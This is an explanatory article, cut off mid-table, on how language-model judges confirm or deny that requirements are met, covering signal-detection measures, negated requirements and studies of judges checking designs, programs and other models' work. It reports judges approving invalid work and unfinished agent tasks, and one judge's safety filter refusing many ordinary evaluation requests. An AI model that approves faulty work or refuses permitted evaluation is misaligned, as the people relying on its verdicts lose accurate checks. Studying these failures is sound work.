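# Why language models confirm and deny that a requirement is met with different accuracy, and what negating the requirement changes

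## What does it mean to confirm or deny a requirement, and how is each measured?

A requirement is a statement that a piece of work has to satisfy. Engineers write requirements for spacecraft and power grids, banks write them for loan files, and examiners write them as the items of a marking scheme. Checking work against a long list of requirements is slow, and people have begun to give the job to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives a requirement and a description of the work, and returns a verdict of met or not met. Reinpold, Schieseck and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLMs for Verifying Technical System Specifications Against Requirements*, gave models written workflows for a smart electricity grid and asked which requirements each workflow fulfilled. Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in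 Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, did much the same with early designs for a moon base and the Hubble Space Telescope. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a checker at Erste Bank in Austria that compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policy. Often the work being checked is the output of another model, in which case researchers call the checking model an "LLM judge" and the list of requirements a rubric.

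A language model judging whether a requirement is met can err in two directions, and it often errs more in one than in the other. It may correctly confirm nearly every requirement that is met but fail to deny half of those that are not, or the reverse. Adding "not" to a requirement can also change the verdict, even when the facts and the meaning stay the same. Measuring either effect requires careful definitions, partly because papers in this area use the same words for opposite things.

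### One requirement, four outcomes

Suppose a space station's description reads: "Two solar arrays charge the main battery. A backup battery takes over if the main one fails." The requirement "the station has a backup battery" is met, so a judge that returns "met" has confirmed it correctly. If the second sentence were instead "There is no other battery on board", the requirement would be unmet, and the judge should deny it.

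Take 200 such descriptions, 100 with a backup battery and 100 that rule one out, and an imaginary judge with the following record.

| | Verdict: met | Verdict: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement is met (100) | correct confirmation: 90 | false denial: 10 |
| Requirement is unmet (100) | false confirmation: 40 | correct denial: 60 |

Confirmation accuracy is the share of met requirements that the judge calls met, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Denial accuracy is the share of unmet requirements that it calls unmet, here 0.60. Each figure uses only one row of the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the same pair as conditional probabilities, called sensitivity and specificity. Both are needed because a judge that approves everything, the paper's limiting case, has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, which makes it useless.

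Precision is the fraction of verdicts of one kind that are right, so it is calculated from a column of the table instead of a row. Of the 130 "met" verdicts, 90 are right, which gives a precision of 0.69. An engineer who reads "met" on a report cares about this number, though it changes with the share of met requirements in the test. Of the 70 "unmet" verdicts, 60 are right, which gives 0.86. Statisticians call this second fraction the negative predictive value, but "precision of the unmet verdicts" is a plainer name.

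Balanced accuracy is the mean of confirmation accuracy and denial accuracy, which is 0.75 for the judge in the table. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges. They show that it is a rescaled version of Youden's J, an older statistic from diagnostic testing that equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one. J is 0 for a judge that guesses or always gives the same verdict, and 1 for a perfect judge. On average, the gap a judge measures between two systems is the true gap multiplied by J. If one system meets 20 percentage points more of its requirements than another, the judge in the table, which has a J of 0.5, will on average measure a gap of 10 points.

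### Telling cases apart, and leaning to one side

Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge errs more on met or unmet requirements. A second judge that confirmed 60 of the met requirements and denied 90 of the unmet ones would also score 0.75, but it would mostly err in the opposite direction, by denying requirements that were met. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between real models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises when it should call an external tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

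Signal-detection theory, which perception researchers use to study how people notice faint signals, provides separate measures of how well a judge distinguishes met requirements from unmet ones and how readily it answers "met". In the theory, each description gives the judge some amount of evidence that the requirement is met. The amount varies from case to case but is higher, on average, when the requirement really is met. The judge answers "met" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for met requirements and the average for unmet ones, in units of the spread around those averages. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

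Write H for confirmation accuracy and F for the false-confirmation rate, which is one minus denial accuracy. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. For the judge in the table, H is 0.90 and F is 0.40, so z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −0.25. This gives d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −(1.28 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.51. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so this judge answers "met" on fairly weak evidence. The second judge has the same d′ but a c of +0.51, so it distinguishes stations with a backup battery from stations without one equally well but needs stronger evidence to answer "met".

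The formulas also show that balanced accuracy still depends partly on the judge's leaning. With d′ at 1.53 and the threshold at the midpoint, both accuracies are 0.78. If the threshold moves far down, to c = −2, confirmation accuracy rises above 0.99 and denial accuracy drops to 0.11. Balanced accuracy is then 0.55, close to chance, even though d′, the judge's ability to tell the cases apart, has not changed. Poor balanced accuracy can therefore come from a badly placed threshold as well as from a low d′.

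d′ and c require finite z values, but a rate of exactly 0 or 1 has none, and small tests often produce such rates. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that audit other models' recommendations, applies the usual fix, the log-linear correction. This correction adds half a case to the count and one case to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976, with a z of 1.98. The assumption of equal spread may also fail. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory with unequal spreads. It also describes the area under the ROC curve, an alternative that needs no assumption about the theory's curves. The ROC curve plots confirmation accuracy against the false-confirmation rate at every possible threshold, so it requires a graded answer, such as a confidence rating, rather than a bare "yes" or "no". An area of 0.5 means no discrimination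 and 1 means perfect discrimination.

The value of c depends on both the judge and the test set. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion estimated from two-way labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, so the same c of −0.5 on two benchmarks may not mean the same strictness. The value also doesn't distinguish a judge that leans towards "met" because it requires little evidence from one that does so because it favours the word "yes".

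### Papers disagree about what is "positive"

Most of these measures come from medicine and machine learning, where one outcome is labelled "positive". The choice of outcome is obvious for a disease test but not for requirements, and authors choose differently. Reinpold and colleagues treat the check as a search for faults, so they count a correctly identified unmet requirement as a true positive. Darm and colleagues instead count a correctly identified met requirement as a true positive, which reverses the meaning of nearly every term derived from "positive".

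| In the terms above | Darm and colleagues | Reinpold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| correct confirmation | true positive | true negative |
| false confirmation | false positive | false negative |
| false denial | false negative | false positive |
| correct denial | true negative | true positive |
| confirmation accuracy | recall | (no name) |
| denial accuracy | (no name) | recall |
| precision of the "met" verdicts | precision | (no name) |
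| precision of the "unmet" verdicts | (no name) | precision |

The imaginary judge from the first table has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.90 under the first convention, and a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.60 under the second. Its F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, is 0.78 under the first and 0.71 under the second, even though its verdicts are the same. Collot and colleagues argue against precision and F1 because swapping the labels replaces precision with a different quantity, whereas it only exchanges sensitivity and specificity. The terms are also easy to confuse. Darm and colleagues write at one point that a precision of 1 indicates the absence of false negatives, but by their own definition it indicates the absence of false positives.

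Signal-detection studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) treats correct answers as the signal and acceptance as the "yes" response, while Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as the hit. The difference matters less here because it leaves d′ unchanged and only reverses the sign of c. Under the second convention, the hit rate is 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H, and z(1 − x) equals −z(x). A negative c in *Beyond Accuracy* therefore means a lean towards rejection, whereas in the formulas above it means a lean towards "met". "Sensitivity" also has two meanings, the true positive rate in machine learning and d′ in signal detection. Calling d′ "discrimination" avoids the confusion.

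From here on, every figure uses the terms defined above, with "met" as the positive class, whichever convention the original paper used. Some figures have to be converted. If a test has equal numbers of met and unmet requirements, and a paper gives the precision P of "met" verdicts and the confirmation accuracy H, the false-confirmation rate is H × (1 − P) / P. For example, the unmodified model in Darm and colleagues' test had a precision of 0.56 and a recall (confirmation accuracy) of 0.97, so its false-confirmation rate was about 0.76 and its denial accuracy was about 0.24.

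### Three places to put a "not"

In the earlier example, where the station has a backup battery, a tester can add a negation to the check in three ways, and the right response is different for each.

| Change | What the judge reads | Correct verdict | Correct answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Is this requirement met: "The station has a backup battery"? | met | yes |
| requirement reversed in meaning | Is this requirement met: "The station has no backup battery"? | unmet | no |
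| requirement negative in form, same meaning | Is this requirement met: "The station is not without a backup battery"? | met | yes |
| question reversed | Is this requirement violated: "The station has a backup battery"? | met | no |

Reversing a requirement's meaning should flip the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) test this by keeping a chatbot's reply to a medical conversation fixed, replacing the rubric criterion with its opposite, and counting how often the judge changes its verdict.

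A requirement can be reworded in the negative without changing its meaning, and the verdict should then stay the same. Han and Kim (2026) wrote such pairs for counselling dialogues in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. One requirement is that the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn, and its negative version is that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising it. If a judge gives the two versions different verdicts, one must be wrong, so this test can detect errors without anyone knowing the right verdict. It misses cases where the judge is wrong on both versions, because the two verdicts still match.

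Reversing the question changes only the word that expresses the verdict, not the requirement or the verdict itself. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, test reasoning with words like "probably" and "might" by asking both "Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?". They chose "false" because a question like "Is it not probable that ...?" can sound like an invitation to agree, which makes a "yes" hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues similarly ask whether using a tool is "a wise choice" or "a mistake", which helps to distinguish a model's strict threshold from its preference for one word.

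A tester who records only the answer words will confuse some of these cases. In the table, the right answer for both the reversed requirement and the reversed question is "no", but "no" denies the requirement in the first case and confirms it in the second.

### When the description is silent, or the requirement does not apply

Unlike the descriptions so far, many real ones don't show whether the requirement is met. If the text reads only "Two solar arrays charge the main battery," the station may or may not have a backup.

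Practice varies on whether missing evidence counts as an unmet requirement. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST on protecting sensitive government data, has two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second may also mean that the assessor could not get enough information. Under Darm and colleagues' labelling rules, a requirement is likewise unfulfilled when direct evidence is lacking or the chain of inference is weak. Voboril's loan checker separates the two cases. Of 396 rule checks, it marked 38 as non-compliant and 25 as missing information, the latter mainly because a rule pointed to documents that the checker could not open. Counting those 25 as non-compliant would have raised the number of unmet rules by two thirds.

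Counting silence as "unmet" makes sense where the designer bears the burden of proof, as with spacecraft. But denial accuracy then combines two skills, recognizing that a text contradicts a requirement and noticing that it never settles it, and a judge may be good at one and bad at the other. Judges may not use a separate verdict for silence even when they have one. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave fact-checking judges the option "not enough evidence" and found that they often returned "supports" or "refutes" anyway. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that a judge treats anything not positively confirmed as wrong. When a description is silent on a requirement, that approach is scored as correct under Darm and colleagues' rules but as an error under Voboril's.

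Sometimes the absence of something from the text is enough to show that a requirement is not met. One of Reinpold and colleagues' requirements is that a workflow contain at least one action named "Set Optimization Horizon". The specification lists the whole workflow, so if the action is not in the text, it is not in the workflow. The same is true of a complete counselling transcript when the requirement is about what the counsellor said. Darm and colleagues' model, however, is given only an extract of the design. The extract starts with the component that best matches the requirement and expands outwards until it reaches a size limit, so a part that is missing from it may well exist elsewhere in the design.

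A requirement is "not applicable" when the facts are clear but there is nothing for it to apply to. Reinpold and colleagues give the example "Every battery must have a dedicated smart meter" for a household that owns no battery. A judge that called this unmet might advise the household to buy a meter for a battery that does not exist. Reinpold and colleagues score applicability separately from fulfilment, and Han and Kim give their judges a third verdict for it. Voboril's checker counts such requirements as met, as do the US defence department's rules for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity, in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*. This is consistent with ordinary logic, in which a statement about every battery is true when there are no batteries.

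In both situations, a requirement and its opposite can correctly receive the same verdict. If the description doesn't mention a backup battery, a judge that counts silence as unmet should deny both "the station has a backup battery" and "the station has no backup battery". If the station has no backup battery, a judge that counts "not applicable" as met should confirm both "every backup battery has a charge monitor" and "no backup battery has a charge monitor". Giving the same verdict to a requirement and its opposite is a mistake only if the requirement applies and the description settles whether it is met.

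## When do models wrongly say that a requirement is met?

Researchers have found false confirmations in checks of engineering designs, computer programs, feedback to students and the work of AI agents. In the worst cases, models confirmed nearly all the met requirements in a test but also about three quarters of the unmet ones. In the tasks most like requirement verification, a model receives a stated requirement and a design or program, and researchers compare its verdict with an independently established answer. In other tasks, the model judges something vaguer, such as whether a comment on a student's program is valid, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would check a specification.

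### Designs checked against requirements

In 2024, a smart-grid experiment by Reinpold and colleagues showed the problem in models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers wrote each requirement twice, in plain English for the language models and as a formal constraint that modelling software could check, so they had reliable verdicts to compare with the models' answers. Four models judged every combination of workflow, requirement list and prompt three times, for 1,944 runs in total. The simplest workflows involved about five types of actors, actions and objects, and the most complex about twenty.

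The two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more often said that an unmet requirement was met when the workflow was more complex. From the simplest workflows to the most complex, denial accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for GPT-4o, from 0.84 to 0.77 for Claude, and from 0.37 to 0.11 for GPT-3.5-turbo. But when GPT-4o and Claude called a requirement unmet, they were right more often on the complex workflows. The precision of their "unmet" verdicts rose from 0.76 to 0.93 for GPT-4o and from 0.68 to 0.87 for Claude.

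The requirement lists also allow a rough estimate of confirmation accuracy, because they averaged between four and five met requirements for every unmet one. By this estimate, GPT-4o's confirmation accuracy was about 0.94 on the simplest workflows and 0.99 on the most complex. Its d′ then rises from about 2.7 to 3.1, while c falls from −0.2 to −0.7. If these estimates are right, GPT-4o became no worse at telling met requirements from unmet ones as the workflows got more complex, but it called requirements met on less evidence. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked which requirements were not fulfilled, so any unmet requirement that a model left out of its answer counted as a false confirmation.

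GPT-4o also missed violations more often when a workflow had fewer of them. Its denial accuracy was 0.92 when a workflow violated three or four requirements but 0.74 when it violated one or two. This matters to engineers because a nearly finished design is likely to have few faults left.

Darm and colleagues found a much wider gap with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their test set had 40 requirements, half for the moon base and half for Hubble. In total, 20 were met and 20 were unmet. The model reasoned step by step and ended with "yes" or "no". It correctly confirmed about 19 of the 20 met requirements but wrongly confirmed about 15 of the 20 unmet ones, which gives the denial accuracy of about 0.24 calculated earlier. Some of the 15 may be requirements that the design extract did not cover, because the labelling rules counted those as unmet.

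Darm and colleagues tried to make the model more cautious in two ways, using 36 other moon-base requirements. They fine-tuned it on answers marked as correct or incorrect, and they tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes but leaves its trained weights alone. The steering targeted attention heads, small components that carry information between the words of a text. For each head, they took the average activity on examples of the desired behaviour, subtracted the average on examples without it, and added a multiple of the difference to the head's output. They searched layer by layer and found that steering a single head, number 24 in layer 14, was enough to change the verdicts. They increased the multiple until the model made no false confirmations on the tuning examples, then looked for a smaller one that confirmed more of the met requirements. They prioritised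 precision because a false confirmation on a spacecraft could be disastrous, whereas an engineer can recheck a false denial.

The table gives the test results for single answers and for the majority verdict of six. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Version of the model | Precision of "met" verdicts | Confirmation accuracy | Denial accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
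|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, single answer | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Unmodified, six votes | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned, single answer | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned, six votes | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| One head steered, single answer | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| One head steered, six votes | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by about ten points. Steering barely changed it for single answers, but with six votes it fell from 0.62 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 that a judge would score by denying every requirement. Voting hurt the steered model because it confirmed met requirements only about a quarter of the time, so "yes" rarely won a majority. The perfect precision is therefore calculated from only one or two "met" verdicts per test. An engineer who rechecked every denial would still have to review 38 or 39 of the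 40 requirements.

Neither fine-tuning nor steering clearly improved the model's ability to tell met requirements from unmet ones. For single answers, d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.2 before any change, 1.1 after fine-tuning and 1.4 with steering. With only 40 requirements, those differences could easily be chance. The criterion c, which measures bias towards answering "met" or "unmet", changed much more, from −1.3 to 0.1 with fine-tuning and to 1.4 with steering. Fine-tuning improved balanced accuracy mainly by removing most of the bias towards "met", while steering replaced it with a similarly strong bias towards "unmet".

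### Programs checked against stated properties

Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because the model can read everything it is judging. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 500 tasks from a competition for software verification tools. Each task paired a C program with a property, such as that the program always terminates or never writes outside its reserved memory. According to formal verification tools, the property held in half the tasks and failed in the rest. This is close to requirement verification, although the properties are far more exact than most engineering requirements.

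In one run, all 14 models together gave 6,994 verdicts, about half on properties that were violated and half on properties that held. They wrongly confirmed a violated property 1,069 times (about 31%) and wrongly denied one that held 148 times (about 4%).

The models differ widely, which the average does not reflect. The table shows six models, first on all programs and then on programs of 101 to 400 lines.

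| Model | Confirmation accuracy, all | Denial accuracy, all | Confirmation accuracy, long | Denial accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.8% | 84.1% | 73.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 56.9% | 97.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 97.8% | 50.2% | 98.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5% | 38.7% | 96.4% | 16.1% |

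Mistral Large 3 has more than thirty times as many parameters as GPT-OSS 20B, yet it missed half of the violations while the smaller model missed about a sixth. Bayer and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. The signal-detection measures suggest, more specifically, that Mistral misses more violations because it has a lower threshold for answering "met". Both models have a d′ of about 2.0, so they separate sound programs from faulty ones about equally well, but c is about −1.0 for Mistral and close to zero for GPT-OSS 20B.

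Length does reduce both models' ability to tell sound programs from ones with violations, with d′ falling to about 1.0 on the long programs. GPT-OSS 20B makes more errors of both kinds on these programs, whereas nearly all of Mistral's extra errors are missed violations. A tester who looked only at sound programs would see Mistral score 98.5% and conclude that length made no difference.

Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the model never considered the inputs or the path through the program that would trigger the fault. In another 27%, the model described the fault and then dismissed it. For example, one program wrote 41 bytes into a structure with room for 40. Devstral 2 worked out both numbers correctly, but argued that the extra byte would not cause a crash because it would land in memory the program could use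 anyway. The requirement ruled out any write beyond the structure, whether or not it caused a crash. In such cases, the model had the relevant fact but failed to apply the requirement as stated.

However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when models compare programs with written specifications, they tend to make the opposite error and say that a requirement is not met when it is.

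### Judging the work of other models

LLM judges often have to decide whether another model's answer is acceptable, which is a looser task because "acceptable" may not have an exact definition. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the judges assessed comments that language models had written to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs. Human experts labelled the comments from six of these models, finding 5,520 valid and 453 invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong correction or refer to code that the student had not written.

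Most of the 14 judges had a confirmation accuracy above 96% and a denial accuracy below 25%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were approved by all 14 judges. Fewer than 8% of the comments were invalid, so the high confirmation accuracy made the judges look better than they were. A judge with accuracies of 96% and 25% would be right about 90.6% of the time, while one that approved every comment would be right 92.4% of the time.

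Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Of the 14 models, it had the highest denial accuracy (53.5%) and the lowest confirmation accuracy (83.8%). It may have been stricter without being better at telling met requirements from unmet ones, since its d′ is about 1.1, the same as that of the hypothetical judge with 96% confirmation accuracy and 25% denial accuracy. Jain and colleagues then test veto voting and a statistical correction as remedies.

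Jain and colleagues' prompt may have encouraged approval, because its only worked example showed a valid comment. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples can strongly affect a judge's decisions, using answers from two video question-answering datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one dataset and 83% in the other, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human raters did. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of theirs. Jain and colleagues did not vary their example, so its effect on their results is unknown.

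In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), four judges decided whether chatbots' answers to difficult questions were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question was whether a state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to undergo medical experiments. Experts had labelled 2,258 of the answers as aligned with the declaration and 1,098 as misaligned. The table shows the judges' results with a prompt that named some of the declaration's principles.

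| Judge | Confirmation accuracy | Denial accuracy | Leniency on borderline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.90 | −24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.82 | −10.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.93 | 0.79 | +5.8 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.99 | 0.26 | +81.6 |

Gemini wrongly accepted 18% of misaligned answers and wrongly rejected 9% of aligned ones. The number of errors was nearly the same for both (198 and 195) because the test had about twice as many aligned answers. Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, was far more lenient than the others, but its figures cover only part of the test because its safety filter refused many requests, especially those with misaligned answers.

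The last column covers 711 other answers that the experts had labelled as partly aligned. It shows the percentage that a judge called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned, so a positive number means leniency. Gemini rejected more of these answers than it accepted, even though on clear cases it accepted a higher percentage of misaligned answers than it rejected of aligned ones. A judge's errors on clear cases therefore don't reliably predict how it will treat borderline ones. Judging answers against the declaration also takes far more interpretation than checking whether a station has a backup battery. In addition, the two experts who labelled the answers had written the questions.

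False acceptances are also the more common error when judges decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In *OSReward* (2026), they outnumbered false rejections by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two thirds of all errors and was every judge's most common error. A smaller group of judges, including GPT-5.2, was stricter and caught more failures but also rejected more successes. This task is fairly similar to requirement verification because the instructions state what the agent had to do. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a milder imbalance when small models mark answers to mathematics and general reasoning problems. Among the three best judges, 60 to 65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. Both results are shares of errors, so they depend partly on how many good and bad items each test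 contained.

### Flawed requirements and a production system

A model can also review requirements before there is any design to check. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, gave ten models 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. The models assessed each requirement against nine categories based on a systems-engineering handbook, such as whether it was unambiguous, complete and necessary. Each model did the review 100 times, making 117 judgements each time. Three human reviewers had agreed that about 30 of the 117 should identify a problem.

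Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the problems and wrongly flagged 11% of the judgements where there was none. GPT-5 found 47% but wrongly flagged 24%. The study's abstract attributes both the 47% and the 11% to the best Anthropic model, but in the detailed results the 47% is GPT-5's. If "met" means that a requirement satisfies a quality criterion, Claude had a denial accuracy of 0.33 and a confirmation accuracy of 0.89, and GPT-5 had 0.47 and 0.76. Both have a low d′, and GPT-5's is lower than Claude's (about 0.6 compared with 0.8), so GPT-5's extra detections probably reflect a greater readiness to flag problems.

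Claude typically found half of the ambiguous requirements but only about one in nine of those that misrepresented the need behind them. Shefa and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is visible in the wording, whereas judging correctness requires understanding the system's purpose. Claude also missed every necessity problem in all 100 runs, though the reported rates imply that only one requirement had such a problem. The models had to list violations, so anything they left out counted as met, as in the smart-grid experiment. These results are only loosely relevant to requirement verification, because judging whether a requirement is well written differs from judging whether a design meets it.

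An automated check in a working product can miss problems for reasons that have little to do with the model's judgement. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers checked transcripts of simulated conversations for faults, such as items in the cart that had not been ordered. The automated check meant to catch failures detected 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another.

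An LLM judge scored the conversations, but the gate ignored its scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring scheme had no category for such problems, so the judge recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". None of these notes led the gate to fail a conversation. The zero detection rate therefore reflects how the developers connected the system and does not measure the judge's denial accuracy.

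The notes also don't show that the judge was good at finding faults. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often it raised suspicions about conversations that had no defects. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 19% of them and the other in 11%. The judge had written notes on 57% of the conversations in the larger set. If the two sets are comparable, many of its notes were probably false alarms.

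## When do models wrongly say that a requirement is not met?

In some studies of short programs, factual claims and formatting rules, models more often deny requirements that are met than confirm requirements that are not. In one test, GPT-4o called 88% of the correct programs in a benchmark incorrect and almost none of the faulty ones correct. Much of that strictness came from the prompt, since GPT-4o called 36% of the same correct programs incorrect when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

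### Correct programs that models reject

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a correct solution to each of over 700 small programming tasks and asked whether the code met the requirement. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public benchmarks of Python functions that describe in plain English what each function should do. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", a second asked for the verdict and then an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and, if the verdict was "no", a corrected program.

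GPT-4o confirmed 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions with the bare prompt, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it also had to offer a fix. It lost about 33 points on each of the other two benchmarks between the bare prompt and the longest one. Gemini 2.0 Flash never lost more than about six points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78.0% to 67.0% on HumanEval, but on MBPP it confirmed more correct solutions when it had to explain (66.1%) than when it didn't (56.9%).

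Every program was correct, so these figures measure confirmation accuracy but not denial accuracy. A score of 52.4% could come from a judge that distinguishes good code from bad very well but needs strong evidence to answer "yes", or from one that guesses at random.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen added the missing faulty programs by pairing each correct program with a faulty one for the same task. For HumanEval, they used existing programs with deliberately inserted bugs. For MBPP, they joined the buggy opening of a program to the rest of the reference solution. QuixBugs already contains faulty and corrected versions. The table shows results for five models on HumanEval and MBPP, the two larger benchmarks. Each cell gives confirmation accuracy and then denial accuracy, in percent.

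| Benchmark and model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: GPT-4o | 73.8 / 97.6 | 41.5 / 100 | 26.8 / 100 |
| HumanEval: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.8 / 97.6 | 65.9 / 98.8 | 64.0 / 99.4 |
| HumanEval: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.4 / 91.5 | 76.8 / 92.7 | 65.9 / 94.5 |
| HumanEval: Mistral Small 3.1 | 64.1 / 93.3 | 68.9 / 85.4 | 51.2 / 95.1 |
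| HumanEval: Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 / 82.9 | 13.4 / 93.3 | 15.9 / 93.9 |
| MBPP: GPT-4o | 64.1 / 96.3 | 25.9 / 100 | 12.1 / near 100 |
| MBPP: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.5 / 93.4 | 44.3 / 93.1 | 37.7 / 94.6 |
| MBPP: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.3 / 89.7 | 64.9 / 88.9 | 60.4 / 92.3 |
| MBPP: Mistral Small 3.1 | 39.1 / 94.8 | 52.2 / 92.9 | 25.7 / 95.7 |
| MBPP: Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 / 96.4 | 8.1 / 99.6 | 11.8 / 98.1 |

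The two rates together can be used to separate strictness (c) from poor judgement (low d′), and for most of these models the longer prompts mainly increased strictness. On HumanEval, Gemini's d′ is about 2.0 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, while its c rises from 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4o's c rises much further, from 0.7 to 1.7. Its d′ seems to fall from 2.6 to about 2.1, but the second figure depends on the log-linear correction, because GPT-4o confirmed no faulty programs with the longest prompt. Llama-3.1-8B is both strict and poor at the task. Its d′ falls from an already low 0.8 to 0.5.

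With the bare prompt, Claude confirmed 73.8% of the correct programs in HumanEval but 41.5% of those in MBPP, mostly because it was worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones in MBPP. Its d′ was 2.6 on HumanEval and 1.3 on MBPP, while its c was similar on the two (0.7 and 0.9). On QuixBugs, which has only 40 pairs, Mistral wrongly denied 40% of the correct programs and wrongly confirmed 40% of the faulty ones, which is not much better than guessing.

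The paired design can't separate a strict threshold from a preference for the word "no", because "no" always meant that the requirement was unmet.

The rates also vary between and within studies, so the direction of the error is much better established than its size. With the bare prompt, GPT-4o confirmed 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 73.8% in the second. Within the second study, Claude's false-denial rate on HumanEval with the longest prompt is 36% in the main results and 46% in the baseline for a later experiment.

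The longest prompt made GPT-4o less useful to a developer than the bare prompt did, because it added far more false denials than it removed false confirmations. On HumanEval, it removed all 4 false confirmations but raised false denials from 43 to 120. On MBPP, it removed nearly all of the 19 false confirmations but raised false denials from 184 to 451.

### What asking for an explanation or a fix does

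Jin and Chen call the effect over-correction. A request to repair a program suggests that something in it needs repairing, so the model assumes there is a fault and finds one. In their second paper, they add that a longer prompt may implicitly change the standard the model applies, for example by leading it to comment on good practice that the requirement doesn't cover.

This account fits the longest prompt, but most of GPT-4o's drop in confirmation accuracy appeared with the prompt that asked for an explanation and did not mention a fix. On HumanEval, that prompt accounted for 30 of the 41 points lost in the 2025 study and 32 of the 47 lost in the 2026 study. The 2026 prompt asked why the code did or did not meet the requirement, so it did not presuppose either answer. Mistral, by contrast, confirmed more correct programs on all three benchmarks when it had to explain its answer.

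Jin and Chen also present the result as surprising because earlier evidence suggested that step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy. But their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model had not written any reasoning when it answered "yes" or "no". The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether reasoning *before* the verdict makes a judge stricter.

The explanations do show the supposed faults. The second study sorted 4,190 explanations for false denials by the main fault given.

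| Complaint about a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong, often with no example of an input that fails | 48.2% |
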